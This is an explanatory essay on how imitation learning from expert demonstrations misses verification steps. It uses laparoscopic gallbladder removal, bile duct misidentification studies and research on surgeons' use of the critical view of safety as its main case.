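# What imitation learners miss when expert demonstrations never show the verification step

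## What does it mean for a demonstration to leave out a check?

In a laparoscopic cholecystectomy, a surgeon removes the gallbladder through small openings in the abdomen, using a camera inside the body to see. Partway through, the surgeon looks at a narrow tube, decides that it is the cystic duct (the short tube from the gallbladder), closes it with clips and cuts it. The camera records the clips and the cut, but the only sign of the decision on the video is that the cut follows.

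Engineers now train robots on recordings of people at work, including surgeons. A recording of an expert doing a task is called a demonstration when it serves as training data. Demonstrations capture checks badly. A check is an act of looking, testing or reasoning whose result decides whether the next action goes ahead. A camera may or may not record that act. A surgeon's glance before a cut, for example, is a check only if what the surgeon sees could stop the cut.

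### Learning by copying

Imitation learning trains a machine to act as an expert does in demonstrations. The machine learns a policy, which is a rule that turns what it observes into its next action. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes ALVINN, a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, as one of the early successes. ALVINN took in a coarse camera image of 30 by 32 units and produced a driving action.

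Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. An engineer collects pairs, each made of a situation s and the action a that the expert took in it. The policy gives every possible action a probability, π(a | s), and training adjusts the policy to minimise the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta et al., 2025) gives this as the standard objective. The penalty for a pair is zero if the policy gave the expert's action a probability of one, and it grows as that probability shrinks. The objective includes neither the expert's reasons nor the actions that the expert considered and dropped.

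Behaviour cloning has a well-known weakness even when the recording is complete. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, explains that training covers the situations in the demonstrations, but a small error, such as a misaligned grasp, can lead the robot into a situation that no demonstration contains. Checks are often meant to catch such errors.

Most video also lacks the action, the second half of each pair. When a person steers a robot by remote control, the robot logs its movements, so every frame comes with an action. A video from an operating theatre or a website has only frames. Researchers can fill the gap with an inverse dynamics model, which takes two successive observations and predicts the action that led from one to the other. They train it on recordings that include actions, use it to label the video, and then train the learner to imitate the labelled actions. But *An Introduction to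 World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that several actions may produce similar outcomes, and *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that labelling errors accumulate in unusual situations, where a learner most needs good labels. Researchers can also train a model to learn its own codes for whatever changes between frames, but someone must still connect those codes to real motor commands.

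*SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a more geometric method to extract actions from surgical video. The software adjusts a three-dimensional model of the instrument until its rendered image matches the frame, then treats the change in position from one frame to the next as the action. The average position error was 6.3 millimetres for a needle driver and 9.5 millimetres for curved scissors, which is rough but was still useful for training in the paper's experiments. All of these methods reconstruct what moved, so if a surgeon held the instruments still for ten seconds to study a duct, any of them would record ten seconds of almost no action.

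### The operation, briefly

The gallbladder lies against the underside of the liver and stores bile. Bile leaves the liver through the common hepatic duct, which the cystic duct joins from the side. Beyond that junction, the duct is called the common bile duct. It carries bile to the gut, and the surgeon must not cut it. A small artery, the cystic artery, supplies the gallbladder with blood.

As StatPearls (2026), an online medical reference, describes the operation, the surgeon first pulls the top of the gallbladder up towards the patient's right shoulder. This opens a triangle between the cystic duct, the common hepatic duct and the edge of the liver. To identify what to cut, the surgeon clears fat and fibrous tissue out of the triangle until only two structures can be seen entering the gallbladder: the cystic duct and the cystic artery. Seeing only these two is one part of a three-part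 test called the critical view of safety. The surgeon then clips the duct and the artery, cuts each between its clips, peels the gallbladder off the liver and draws it out in a bag, usually through the opening at the navel. If the surgeon has reason to suspect an injury or a stone in the ducts, they may also take a cholangiogram, an X-ray of the bile ducts after an injection of dye.

In laparoscopic gallbladder removal, the relevant error is misidentifying a duct. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Abdallah, Sedky and Sedky, 2025) describes the surgeon mistaking the common bile duct for the cystic duct, then clipping and dividing it. The surgeon can do this with good technique, so a policy that copied the hand movements perfectly could also reproduce the injury.

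### How a check goes missing

Some checks happen only in a person's head, so a recording doesn't show them. A person writing an email types "Anna", considers which of two Annas the address belongs to, and clicks send, but a screen recording shows only the name and the click. The surgeon considers whether the tube could be the common bile duct, recalls how the two ducts usually run, and is satisfied that it isn't. A video of a colleague who never considered the question might look the same.

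Other checks use information that the recording lacks. A video of a parent dipping an elbow into bathwater shows the dip but not the temperature. In the operating theatre, the missing information may be the resistance of tissue against an instrument, a cholangiogram on a separate screen, or speech. *How do I do it*, a guide to surgical technique, recommends that the surgeon and assistant pause before any clipping or cutting to confirm what they are looking at, and a video without sound does not record what they say.

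A hidden variable is a factor that influenced the expert's action but is absent from the learner's observations. It can do more damage than leaving an action unexplained. Osa and colleagues describe a person who walks around an obstacle that the robot's sensors do not register. The robot learns the detour and keeps making it after the obstacle is gone.

The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, tested how leaving out a check affects what a robot learns. The robot had to pick up a block with the nearer hand, but the block started outside its field of view. In one set of demonstrations, the operator stood in the room, saw the block directly and reached for it. In another, the operator had only the robot's view but already knew where the block was. Policies trained on these two sets chose the correct arm in 50% and 53% of trials,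 about the rate expected by chance. In the last set, the operator leaned the robot over to look before choosing an arm, and the policy trained on it chose correctly in all 30 trials. That policy completed the whole task in only 60% of trials, but this was still higher than the 33% and 40% for the other two.

The coin toss follows from how behaviour cloning is trained. Suppose that half the demonstrations starting from the same picture use the left arm and half use the right. The policy with the lowest average penalty then assigns each arm a probability of one half, and a thousand more demonstrations with the same information missing would not change that. The case of the operator who shared the robot's view is more instructive. The cameras captured everything the operator could see, but the missing information was in the operator's memory, so matching the sensors of expert and learner was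 not enough.

A gallbladder surgery policy with the same gap would probably seem less confused. If surgeons clip and cut the tube in nearly every video where it has been cleared, then clipping and cutting is the best prediction from the picture alone. The policy would proceed with high confidence but without any of the surgeon's reasons for doing so.

Demonstrations of looking, like those in the last set, are uncommon. According to *Vision in Action* (2025), most robot imitation systems do not include active perception, meaning movements made to see or find out something. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) offers a practical reason: good examples are awkward to collect, because the operator may have to see through a camera on the robot's wrist instead of using their own eyes.

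A demonstration can also leave out a check because it was done before recording began. An electrician switches off the power in the basement, then comes upstairs and starts filming the replacement of a socket. Viewers see the electrician handle bare wires but don't see the power being switched off. Chen and colleagues set their robot a surgical cutting task with a similar gap. Scissors approach a tube, line up with the cutting site and cut. Three clips are already on the tube when the task begins. The tube may be the cystic duct or the cystic artery, and either is safe to cut because someone identified it before the first frame. This is a sensible way to study cutting, but it gives the policy no chance to learn identification.

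Data cleaning can also remove a check that was in the original recording. Robot researchers routinely delete stretches in which nothing moves. *SCAP* (2026) drops every step in which no joint turns by at least 0.0001 radians and the gripper stays equally still, however short the pause. The first movement after the pause then becomes the correct next action for the frame before it. If the operator had paused to check, the cleaned demonstration teaches the robot to act as soon as it arrives. *MolmoAct2* (2026), which describes a large robot model, reports using 74,604 episodes from a public dataset, all successful and "free of significant pauses".

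Perhaps few of those pauses were checks. *FAST* (2025), which filters the same dataset, explains that the idle steps usually come from operators resetting a hand controller. But *MoMaGen* (2025) deletes motionless segments that arise because operators find depth hard to judge in simulation and hesitate before a grasp. An operator who waits until the distance looks right is checking it. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) likewise finds that pauses and small movements in expert data often occur where a task demands precision.

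Engineers nevertheless have a reason to delete these pauses. *MoMaGen* points out that still segments do the most harm to policies with a short memory, and one of the two policies it trains receives only the current observation. The start and end of a pause look alike to such a policy, so it has no way to determine when the pause should end. The initial policies in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, which were trained on data that kept the small movements, often stalled at these points because they had learned to pause but not what prompted the expert to continue.

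Finally, the expert may never have made the check. A driver can change lanes for years without looking over a shoulder and not have an accident. After a Gulfstream business jet crashed at Bedford, Massachusetts, in May 2014, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the pilots had tried to take off with the flight controls locked. A routine test of the controls would have alerted them, but they had not done the complete test before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs in that aircraft. They were not unusual. The magazine Flying reports an industry survey of 144,000 business flights in which nearly 18% had an incomplete control check or none. A filter that keeps successful episodes would have kept almost all of those flights.

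In surgery, the equivalent is a surgeon who applies the clips in a patient with easy anatomy without first confirming anything. The operation ends well and the video looks exemplary. The omission is sometimes not a lapse, since *StatPearls* presents the cholangiogram as something to consider when there is cause for suspicion. Either way, more cameras and microphones would not help, because the surgeon did no check for them to record.

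### The check that always passes

Suppose the demonstrations do show the check. Every morning for a year, a person locks the front door and tugs the handle, and the door holds. A learner that copies these recordings will tug the handle, but it has no example of what to do if the door opens.

Surgery has checks of this kind that are easy to see on video. Abdallah and colleagues describe the time-out, a deliberate pause at set points in the operation, including just before clipping. The assistant draws the camera back for a wide view, and the surgeon finds five fixed landmarks before going on. If the surgeon goes on to clip in every demonstration, two different policies fit the data equally well. One clips if the landmarks are where they should be and otherwise stops, while the other draws the camera back, waits a little and clips regardless. Both give the recorded action a probability of one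 each time, so both incur zero penalty and the behaviour cloning objective can't distinguish them. The policies act differently only when a patient's landmarks are in the wrong place.

The block experiment did not have this problem because the result of the robot's look varied. Sometimes the block was on the left and sometimes on the right, and the operator's next movement varied with it, so the data contained the link between seeing and acting. The look was similar to a check but not strictly one, since it settled which arm to use and not whether to act at all. For a check before a cut, the matching data would include operations in which the surgeon looked, was not satisfied, and did something else, such as dissecting further, calling a colleague, or turning to a bailout (leaving the standard operation for a safer alternative). Such operations happen, but a dataset of clean, complete, successful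 cuts excludes them by design.

One moment in an operation can have several of these gaps at once. For example, the surgeon may read a normal cholangiogram on a second screen that is off camera, an editor may trim the wait, and the X-ray may be normal in every other video in the collection too. The gaps also need different fixes. A second camera could capture the X-ray, and uncut footage would restore the wait. Neither would show what the surgeon thought while reading the image, a check that the surgeon habitually skips, or what happens when the X-ray shows the wrong duct.

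## Why do skilled surgeons cut the wrong duct?

A surgeon who cuts the common bile duct has usually handled the instruments well. The main evidence is a study of 252 patients with major bile duct injuries from laparoscopic gallbladder removal. *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries* (Way, Stewart and colleagues, 2003) reports the results. The patients had come to the team for assessment or repair, so the researchers could compare what the first surgeon believed with what had happened. They took the surgeon's beliefs from the operative report, often dictated before anyone knew of the injury, and checked them against X-rays, the findings of later repair operations and, in 22 cases, an unedited videotape of the original operation.

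The injuries were divided into four classes. The last class involves the right hepatic duct, which drains the right side of the liver into the common hepatic duct.

| Class | Share | Damage | How it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 7% | A cut partway through the common bile duct | The surgeon mistook it for the cystic duct but noticed in time (72%), or a small cut made for a cholangiogram ran on into the main duct (28%) |
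| II | 22% | Damage to the side of the common hepatic duct | The surgeon worked too close to a duct hidden by tissue or blood, often using clips or heat |
| III | 61% | A complete cut through the common bile duct, with a length of duct removed | The surgeon mistook it for the cystic duct |
| IV | 10% | Damage to the right hepatic duct or one of its branches | The surgeon mistook it for the cystic duct (64%) or hit it unseen (36%) |

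The team then sorted the errors into faults of perception, of knowledge or judgement, and of skill. They classed an error as misperception if the surgeon deliberately cut one duct believing it to be another, or damaged an unseen duct while working at what seemed a safe distance. They classed it as a fault of knowledge or judgement if the surgeon departed from the standard procedure, or operated laparoscopically on a patient for whom that was inappropriate. Faults of skill were clumsy dissection, such as accidentally cutting or burning a correctly identified duct. By these criteria, misperception was the primary cause of 97% of the injuries and faults of skill were the primary cause of 3%. Faults of knowledge or judgement contributed to some injuries but were the primary cause of none.

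### How the common bile duct comes to look like the cystic duct

A class III injury begins before the surgeon cuts anything. The lower end of the gallbladder, the infundibulum, narrows into the cystic duct. In these patients, adhesions (bands of fibrous tissue) held the infundibulum against the common bile duct and hid the cystic duct. When the surgeon pulled on the gallbladder, the common bile duct stood out and seemed to run straight into the gallbladder's base, where a surgeon expects the cystic duct. The direction of the pull could strengthen the resemblance. Pulling the infundibulum sideways opens the triangle between the ducts, but on six of the tapes the surgeon pulled mainly towards the patient's head, which brought the two ducts into line.

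The surgeon then started clearing tissue below the triangle, around the wrong tube. This made the mistake harder to see because, as the common bile duct came free, it began to move with the gallbladder, as a cystic duct would. Once the duct was bare, the surgeon clipped it and deliberately cut it.

Everything after that followed from the same mistake. Surgeons then separated the gallbladder from the liver, working on the wrong side of the main duct. They often mistook the right hepatic artery, which lies in this area and supplies the right side of the liver, for the small cystic artery and cut it. They also mistook the upper part of the main duct for an adhesion or a minor "accessory" duct. When they cut through that too, they removed a length of the main duct along with the gallbladder.

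Way and colleagues compare the surgeon's experience to the Kanizsa triangle, a drawing of three black discs with a wedge missing from each. Most people see a white triangle across the discs, although nobody drew one, and knowing this does not make it disappear. The visual system fills gaps with whatever is most likely to be there. A surgeon looking at ducts half covered by fat and blood fills the gaps from memory, and in most patients a tube that seems to run into the gallbladder is the cystic duct. This is an argument by analogy, since nobody tested the perception of the surgeons involved.

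The researchers suspected that the loss of touch mattered most. In open surgery, surgeons can feel the size, firmness and edges of structures hidden by tissue, whereas laparoscopic surgeons work almost entirely from a flat image. The researchers noted that injuries of the class III pattern had been relatively uncommon before laparoscopy. But Hugh (2008), a surgeon, finds no firm evidence in *The Psychology and Heuristics of Cholecystectomy-Related Bile Duct Injury* that touch helps identify ducts, and considers the injuries similar in frequency and type under both methods. One case in the thesis was an open operation in which an experienced surgeon removed part of the right hepatic duct.

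Whichever view about touch is right, the recording shows nearly everything a laparoscopic surgeon sees, so a learner trained on the video gets nearly the same picture that the surgeon misread.

### Clues that nobody acted on

In 188 of the 252 operations (75%), the surgeon finished without suspecting an injury. Surgeons recognised the other 64 injuries during the operation, but only 15 of them early enough to limit the damage. In 57 cases (22%), the operative report recorded nothing unusual. In 33 operations the surgeon had trouble seeing and switched to open surgery, but even with the wider view discovered the injury in only six.

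The 22 tapes came from 22 different surgeons, all of whom Way and colleagues judged adequately skilled. There was little bleeding, and the surgeons separated the layers of tissue cleanly, though in retrospect incompletely. Thirteen of the tapes showed class III injuries. Knowing the outcome, the researchers found what they call subtle clues on these tapes. The clips did not reach fully across the duct, which was too wide to be a cystic duct. Extra lymphatic tissue often surrounded it. On all 13 tapes, a viewer could follow the duct down behind the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, where the common bile duct runs.

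On eight tapes the common hepatic duct, the part of the main duct above the cut, also came into view. Four of the eight surgeons recognised it, and the researchers could find no difference between the tapes to explain why the others did not. In one class IV operation, the researchers could not find the moment of injury on the tape, even though they knew an injury had happened.

Surgeons correctly interpreted nine of the 43 routine X-rays of the bile ducts (cholangiograms) that showed the problem, although X-rays should have been harder to misread. They had taken 60 routine cholangiograms in all, with no particular suspicion of an injury. On a normal image, dye fills the ducts down to the gut and up into the liver. If the surgeon has put the catheter into the common bile duct by mistake, the dye may run only downwards. Surgeons misread the other 34 images. In 28 they overlooked the missing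 upper ducts or a narrowing where the catheter went in, and in six they accepted an image as normal although the catheter was in the right hepatic duct. For two of the nine correct readings, the surgeon had cut the duct before the film was developed, so those X-rays could not have prevented the cut and were not checks in the sense used here.

Surgeons who ordered a cholangiogram because they suspected an injury found it in 17 of 18 cases. The comparison is not entirely fair, because something had already alerted them. Still, the gap is large for the same kind of image, and it fits the explanation Way and colleagues offer, confirmation bias. People who have committed to a judgement tend to discount evidence against it.

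Dekker and Hugh (2008), in *Laparoscopic bile duct injury*, found much the same pattern in 49 patients with a severed main bile duct. Misidentification caused 42 of the injuries (86%). The surgical team missed the injury during the operation in 70% of cases, and in 57% the delay continued afterwards. They attribute this to cognitive fixation, in which a person keeps to one interpretation despite contrary evidence, and to plan continuation, in which a person keeps following a plan after the reasons for it no longer apply.

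Hugh's thesis, which covers a series of the same size with nearly identical figures, describes how this happened to a 49-year-old man. The cholangiogram showed dye flowing only downwards, and the surgeon told the assistant that this was "nothing to worry about". Bile leaked during the dissection, and the surgeon put it down to an accessory duct. The next day the patient had pain and a swollen abdomen, which the surgeon attributed to a sluggish bowel. A scan then showed fluid in the abdomen, supposedly left over from rinsing. When bile appeared in the drain, the surgeon thought a serious leak unlikely "because I saw the cystic duct well". On the fourth day the surgeon reopened the abdomen, found the leak and stitched over it without recognising the cut end of the main duct. The patient died 17 days after the first operation.

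Each explanation was plausible on its own. The surgeon remembered identifying the duct and treated that memory as evidence against every new sign, even though the identification itself was in doubt.

### What the 97% means

*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software for recognising this anatomy, still cites the 97% figure as the result of a landmark analysis. But much of that figure follows from the criteria for misperception. Hugh, quoting the paper with Dekker, notes that no surgeon would knowingly cut the common bile duct. Any deliberate cut of the wrong duct therefore counts as misperception, whether the surgeon examined the anatomy thoroughly or took only a quick look.

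Way and colleagues define misperception even more generously when the surgeon could not see the duct. In the videotaped class II operations, surgeons placed clips in areas they had not fully exposed, in one case rapidly to control bleeding. Way and colleagues classify this as misperception because the surgeon believed the duct was farther away, though many people would call it poor judgement to clip what one cannot see.

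Going by the class figures, about 72% of the 252 injuries involved mistaking one duct for another, and nearly all the rest of the 97% involved a duct the surgeon did not see. *Impact of AI system on recognition for anatomical landmarks*, a Japanese study, attributes roughly 60% of injuries to misidentified landmarks, which is closer to the 72% than to the 97%. Dekker and Hugh's 86% is higher partly because their series consisted of severed ducts, so it left out most class II injuries.

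Both series also consist of patients whom other doctors referred to specialists or whose cases had legal consequences. Hugh acknowledges that this may over-represent bad outcomes. It probably inflates the share of missed injuries too, since a surgeon who notices a small cut and repairs it at once has less reason to refer the patient. Hugh also had to infer what the surgeons were thinking from the injury and its aftermath, often using a sketchy report, because guilt and fear of litigation kept many of them from talking.

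Hindsight is a problem for the clues on the tapes too. Hugh and Dekker's review of negligence cases, *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence*, describes how people who know that something happened overestimate how well they could have predicted it. The researchers watching the class III tapes knew which duct the surgeon was about to cut. They also had no matching set of tapes from operations that went well, so they could not say how often a clip looks too short or extra lymphatic tissue appears when the surgeon has the correct duct.

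These objections do little to weaken the finding about skill. The tapes show surgeons with competent technique dividing the wrong structure, and hindsight is more likely to make a reviewer judge technique too harshly than too leniently. But the study cannot establish that the surgeons had done everything reasonable to avoid being deceived.

### Was the method at fault?

Steven Strasberg, a surgeon who repairs these injuries, thinks that many of them had not. Strasberg, Eagon and Drebin (2000), in *The "Hidden Cystic Duct" Syndrome and the Infundibular Technique of Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, blame a way of identifying the duct called the infundibular technique. The surgeon isolates a tube, follows it up to the gallbladder and looks for the place where it widens into the funnel. The surgeon takes this widening as proof that the tube is the cystic duct.

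The common bile duct can also appear to widen. Higher up, it divides into the cystic duct and the common hepatic duct, and if inflamed tissue covers the fork, its two diverging sides look like the start of a funnel. Strasberg and colleagues call this a false infundibulum. A surgeon can carry out the technique correctly and still identify the wrong duct. The critical view of safety, which the same group prefers, leaves little tissue in the triangle that could conceal a duct.

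The evidence came from 21 operative reports of the classic injury. In 17 of the operations, the surgeon had isolated and cut the supposed cystic duct as the first step in dissecting the triangle. None of the 21 surgeons had cleared the triangle beforehand. Ten of the 17 surgeons gave a reason for believing that the tube was the cystic duct, and eight of those ten said that it seemed to come from the gallbladder. One surgeon had followed the tube onto the gallbladder for 1.5 centimetres and took this as proof. Four patients had a cholangiogram. The dye did not reach the upper ducts in any of them, but three of the surgeons saw nothing wrong and cut the tube.

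Both groups believe that an illusion deceived the surgeon, but they disagree about whether a better procedure would have exposed it. Way and colleagues' criteria could not settle this, because an error counted as one of judgement only if the surgeon departed from the orthodox operation. According to Strasberg and colleagues, the infundibular technique was usually the one in textbooks. If a surgeon followed the textbook into a false infundibulum, the error would therefore count as misperception.

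Twenty-one injuries with no comparison group cannot show that the technique is riskier, because most surgeons may have been working that way without harm. Some of Way's team later supplied a comparison. *Operative Reports* (Stewart, Hunter and colleagues, 2010) examined 125 reports of uncomplicated operations and 125 of operations with a bile duct injury. The key elements of an adequate dissection of the triangle appeared in 24.8% of the uncomplicated reports and in none of the others. This difference supports Strasberg, but about three-quarters of the uncomplicated reports did not describe such a dissection either.

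Some of those surgeons may have achieved the critical view without recording it. In a malpractice case that Goldberg and Feldman recount, the surgeon called the operation "uneventful" and later testified to having achieved the view. The report did not mention it, and the surgeon explained that it was customary to note the view only when it could not be achieved. A thorough dissection does not rule out the error either. *Surgical safety update*, from the Royal College of Surgeons of Edinburgh (RCSEd), describes an operation in which the surgeon fully dissected the triangle but misread the cholangiogram and removed the bile duct.

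The two groups also differ on when to expect trouble. Inflammation had made the operation harder in 12 of Strasberg's 21 cases. In *Error traps and vasculo-biliary injury in laparoscopic and open cholecystectomy*, Strasberg describes the infundibular technique as an error trap, a method that usually works but tends to fail in certain circumstances. Way's class III tapes, however, showed no extensive inflammation masking the anatomy, and six of the reports in Hugh's series describe a thin-walled, mobile gallbladder without adhesions. A surgeon who became careful only when the gallbladder looked inflamed would have had no warning in those patients.

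The method account seems to explain better why surgeons didn't catch the deception, though it rests on written reports. Way's account is better at explaining why they still believed they had the right duct after cutting the wrong one.

### Negligence and who gets to judge

Way and colleagues argued from their findings that the usual misperception does not meet the legal definition of negligence, because it happens below the level of conscious control, and that a rate of about one injury in 1,000 operations may be near the limit of human performance. The second claim is doubtful. *Prevention of bile duct injury* (2014), a review of research on expertise, reports that some surgeons cause significantly fewer injuries than others, which would be hard to explain if everyone were already near the limit.

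After 12 years of depositions and trials, Strasberg sorted expert witnesses in *Biliary Injury in Laparoscopic Surgery* (2005) into those who think misidentification is almost always negligent, those who think it sometimes is, and those who think it almost never is. Most were in the middle group, who ask whether the surgeon used an accepted method of identification and followed it to its end point. By that standard, a surgeon misled by the infundibular technique might not be negligent, because the technique was still widely used, although Strasberg wanted surgeons to abandon it or confirm the result with a cholangiogram.

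Surgeons' explanations for bile duct injuries appear to depend on whether they have caused one. Gordon-Weeks, Samarendra and colleagues surveyed 117 UK surgeons for *Surgeons Opinions of Legal Practice in Bile Duct Injury Following Cholecystectomy*. Of those who had caused a bile duct injury, 34% named an error by the surgeon or the healthcare system as the most important cause of such injuries, compared with 74% of those who had not. The response rate was 43%, and the survey cannot show whether causing an injury teaches surgeons something or makes them defensive. Still, it suggests that grades on training videos will depend partly on which surgeons are hired to grade them.

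### What a filter for smooth technique would keep

Suppose an engineer wants to train a policy on the good videos from a set of 10,000 gallbladder removals. The engineer keeps those with clean dissection, little bleeding, no interruptions and no reported complications. At Way and colleagues' estimated rate, about ten of the 10,000 patients have a major bile duct injury, and in seven or eight of those operations the surgeon finishes without suspecting it. Most of those seven or eight videos would probably pass the filter. The engineer could remove them later by following up the patients, but in Strasberg and colleagues' series the diagnoses made after surgery came two days to three weeks later.

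Successful operations are a larger problem for behaviour cloning than ten bad videos in 10,000, which would hardly change what it learns. In many of the successful operations, the surgeon may have identified the duct by its funnel shape alone and been right, because the shape is nearly always a reliable guide. Neither a smoothness filter nor perfect follow-up would remove these videos. A policy trained on them could learn to cut any bare tube that widens into the gallbladder. It would then cut the wrong duct in a patient whose cystic duct is hidden, as the surgeons in the bad videos did.

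The filter could also discard some of the most useful recordings. Eight surgeons on Way's tapes had the upper part of the severed duct in view. Four recognised it and so had reason to stop and deal with the injury, while the other four could carry on smoothly to the end.

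## Do required checks prevent the error?

Surgeons already have a stricter test than the funnel shape. Strasberg and his colleagues named it the critical view of safety in 1995 and designed it to prevent the misidentification that Way and colleagues later described. Professional societies in many countries now recommend it. Anyone who trains a machine on surgical video needs to know how often surgeons perform the test, because the machine will learn from their practice, not their guidelines.

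### What the critical view rules out

*Strategies for Minimizing Bile Duct Injuries*, a guide from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), gives three criteria. The surgeon must first clear fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the ducts and the liver, which exposes the fork that a false infundibulum hides. The surgeon does not have to uncover the common bile duct.

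The surgeon must also separate the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver. This exposes part of the cystic plate, the fibrous sheet on which the gallbladder lies. While the two organs are still attached, an artery or duct that runs close behind the gallbladder on its way to the liver can seem to end at the gallbladder. Once there is a gap between them, the surgeon can see whether the artery or duct continues into the liver. This protects the right hepatic artery and any stray duct from the right side of the liver. According to *Iatrogenic Bile Duct Injury Associated with Anomalies*, surgeons most often mistake such a duct or the common bile duct for the cystic duct.

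Lastly, the surgeon should see exactly two structures entering the gallbladder. If one of them is the common bile duct, the rest of the main duct will run from the same place up towards the liver, bringing the count to three. The count can also exceed two when the surgeon has identified the structures correctly, because the cystic artery sometimes divides early, as Abdallah and colleagues explain, which leaves an extra branch to clip.

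SAGES advises confirming the critical view from the front and from the back. To achieve this view, the surgeon removes any tissue that could hide evidence of a misidentification and then looks for that evidence, whereas a surgeon using the infundibular technique looks for a resemblance to the expected anatomy.

Researchers often grade the view from video or photographs on a six-point scale, with up to two points for each criterion. *Assessment of Structured Education on Young Surgeons' Ability* (El Sayed, Abd El Naser and colleagues, 2025) counts five points or more as satisfactory. An operation can therefore pass with one criterion only partly met, although a reviewer who marked each criterion as met or unmet might fail it. Such differences in scoring are one reason published success rates vary so much.

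### When the surgeon cannot get the view

If the surgeon cannot get the view, SAGES recommends stopping before the dissection reaches dangerous tissue, getting help from another surgeon and finishing the operation more safely. The surgeon can remove only part of the gallbladder (a subtotal cholecystectomy), insert a tube to drain it, or switch to open surgery. Abdallah and colleagues consider subtotal removal the best bailout currently available. Another option is the fundus-first approach, in which the surgeon starts at the far end of the gallbladder and works towards the ducts. However, a surgeon who cuts too deep can enter the sheath around the vessels and ducts of the right liver and injure them.

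SAGES treats difficulty getting the view as a benefit of the method, because it warns the surgeon of danger. *Analysis of Failure to Achieve the Critical View of Safety (CVS)* reports that the view is unattainable in around 10% of operations. If surgeons always made the check and acted on the result, about nine in ten recordings would show the view and the rest would show a bailout.

Practice can be very different. Addasi, Al-Sabe' and colleagues (2025), in *Patient and surgeon predictors of achieving the critical view of safety*, followed 150 operations at Jordan University Hospital. According to the surgeons' own notes, they did not achieve the view in 47. Nobody took a cholangiogram or switched to open surgery, and every patient had the whole gallbladder removed. Some surgeons may have identified the duct in another way, and no patient had a bile duct injury. Still, there is little sign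 that failing to get the view changed the operation, so the view hardly worked as a check.

### A five-second pause in Strasbourg

In December 2018, two researchers gave a short talk at the morning staff meeting of a surgical department in Strasbourg. They asked the surgeons to stop for five seconds before clipping or cutting the cystic duct or artery, point out the three criteria of the critical view and say them aloud to the assistant. The surgeons received no other teaching on the view during the study. Mascagni, Rodríguez-Luna and colleagues (2021), in *Intraoperative time out to promote the implementation of the critical view*, compared videos of 171 operations from the year before the talk with 172 from the year after. Two reviewers marked each criterion as met or unmet, and a third settled their disagreements.

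| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Video shows all three criteria | 15.9% | 44.1% |
| Video shows only two structures entering the gallbladder | 54.1% | 71.7% |
| Video shows the triangle cleared | 32.5% | 59.3% |
| Video shows the lower gallbladder separated from the liver | 26.8% | 64.1% |
| Written report records the two structures | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| Written report mentions the critical view | 1.3% | 28.8% |
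| Surgeon bailed out | 8.2% | 15.7% |
| Median time to the first clip | 17 min 26 s | 23 min 12 s |

The figures for video and written reports leave out operations that ended in a bailout. Consultants improved from 29.3% to 50.9%, and senior residents, who did most of the operations, improved from 7.2% to 39.1%.

Surgeons took nearly six minutes longer to reach the first clip, which a five-second pause cannot explain. Most likely, they spent longer clearing the triangle because they expected to have to point at it. If so, much of the benefit came from more thorough dissection before the pause. The camera recorded that dissection, so an imitation learning policy could copy it without access to the surgeon's thoughts.

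The rise in bailouts suggests that some surgeons took a failed check seriously. Nearly all of the increase came from the fundus-first approach, which rose from 7 operations to 22, while subtotal removals rose only from 2 to 3. Yet in the year after the talk, surgeons completed 145 operations without a bailout, and in 81 of them the reviewers did not see all three criteria. So even in a department that had asked for the check, more than half of the recordings of standard operations showed surgeons going ahead without passing it.

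The success rate rose to almost 70% soon after the talk, then settled at around 45% by the end of the year. Mascagni and colleagues infer that the surgeons knew how to get the view and that some may have stopped pausing, but no observer in the operating theatre checked whether they paused.

In the first year, surgeons recorded identifying the cystic duct and artery in 96.7% of reports, but the reviewers could see two structures and no others in only 54.1% of videos. Many of these surgeons presumably had the correct duct and artery, but they had not cleared away enough tissue to show that nothing else was there. A researcher who used the reports to label the videos would mark nearly all of them as having passed this part of the check.

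The study had no control group, so other changes in the department could have contributed. More patients in the second year had previously had an inflamed gallbladder (51.7%, up from 39.2%). This could account for some of the extra time and bailouts, but is unlikely to have made the view easier to get. People may also behave better when they know they are being studied. The department routinely recorded operations in both years, which should have limited this effect, but the surgeons had just heard what the researchers wanted to see. Mascagni, who gave the talk, was also one of the two video reviewers.

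No patient had a major bile duct injury in either year. At a rate of three per 1,000, all 343 operations together would produce about one such injury, so the study was too small to show whether the pause prevents them. There were five bile leaks, two before the talk and three after.

El Sayed and colleagues tested teaching instead of a pause. Ten junior surgeons in Cairo each did two operations before a session on the view and two after it. Senior surgeons scored the videos without knowing which operations came before the session. The view was satisfactory in 8 of 20 operations before the session and 19 of 20 after it. The surgeons wrongly reported the view in ten of the first 20 operations and in none of the second 20. The session introduced them to the scoring tool the reviewers used, and an investigator attended every operation, so the result shows what these surgeons could do under observation.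 Given the decline in Strasbourg, the rate would probably be below 95% a year later.

### Does the view lower the number of injuries?

The largest recent synthesis found no statistical link between the critical view of safety and bile duct injury, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the view works. *Risk factors and mitigating measures associated with bile duct injury during cholecystectomy* (Burns, Connor and colleagues, 2025) drew on 31 studies covering 6.5 million operations and 18,259 injuries. Only four of those studies dealt with the view, and the synthesis did not pool them. Two compared it with other ways of dissecting but had too few injuries to detect a difference. A third found no association with injury, but only 12.4% of its operation notes described the view correctly. The fourth was a survey in which 21.8% of 446 surgeons could identify the elements of the view.

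An Italian study suggests the opposite. In *The critical view of safety during laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, Sgaramella, Gurrado and colleagues (2020) analysed 604 operations from 30 departments. Surgeons who reported achieving the view had to send a photograph or video to an outside auditor. After adjustment for other illnesses and waist size, the odds of a duct injury or bleeding were 72% lower with the view. The confidence interval for this reduction ran from 2% to 92%, so the true effect could be very large or close to zero.

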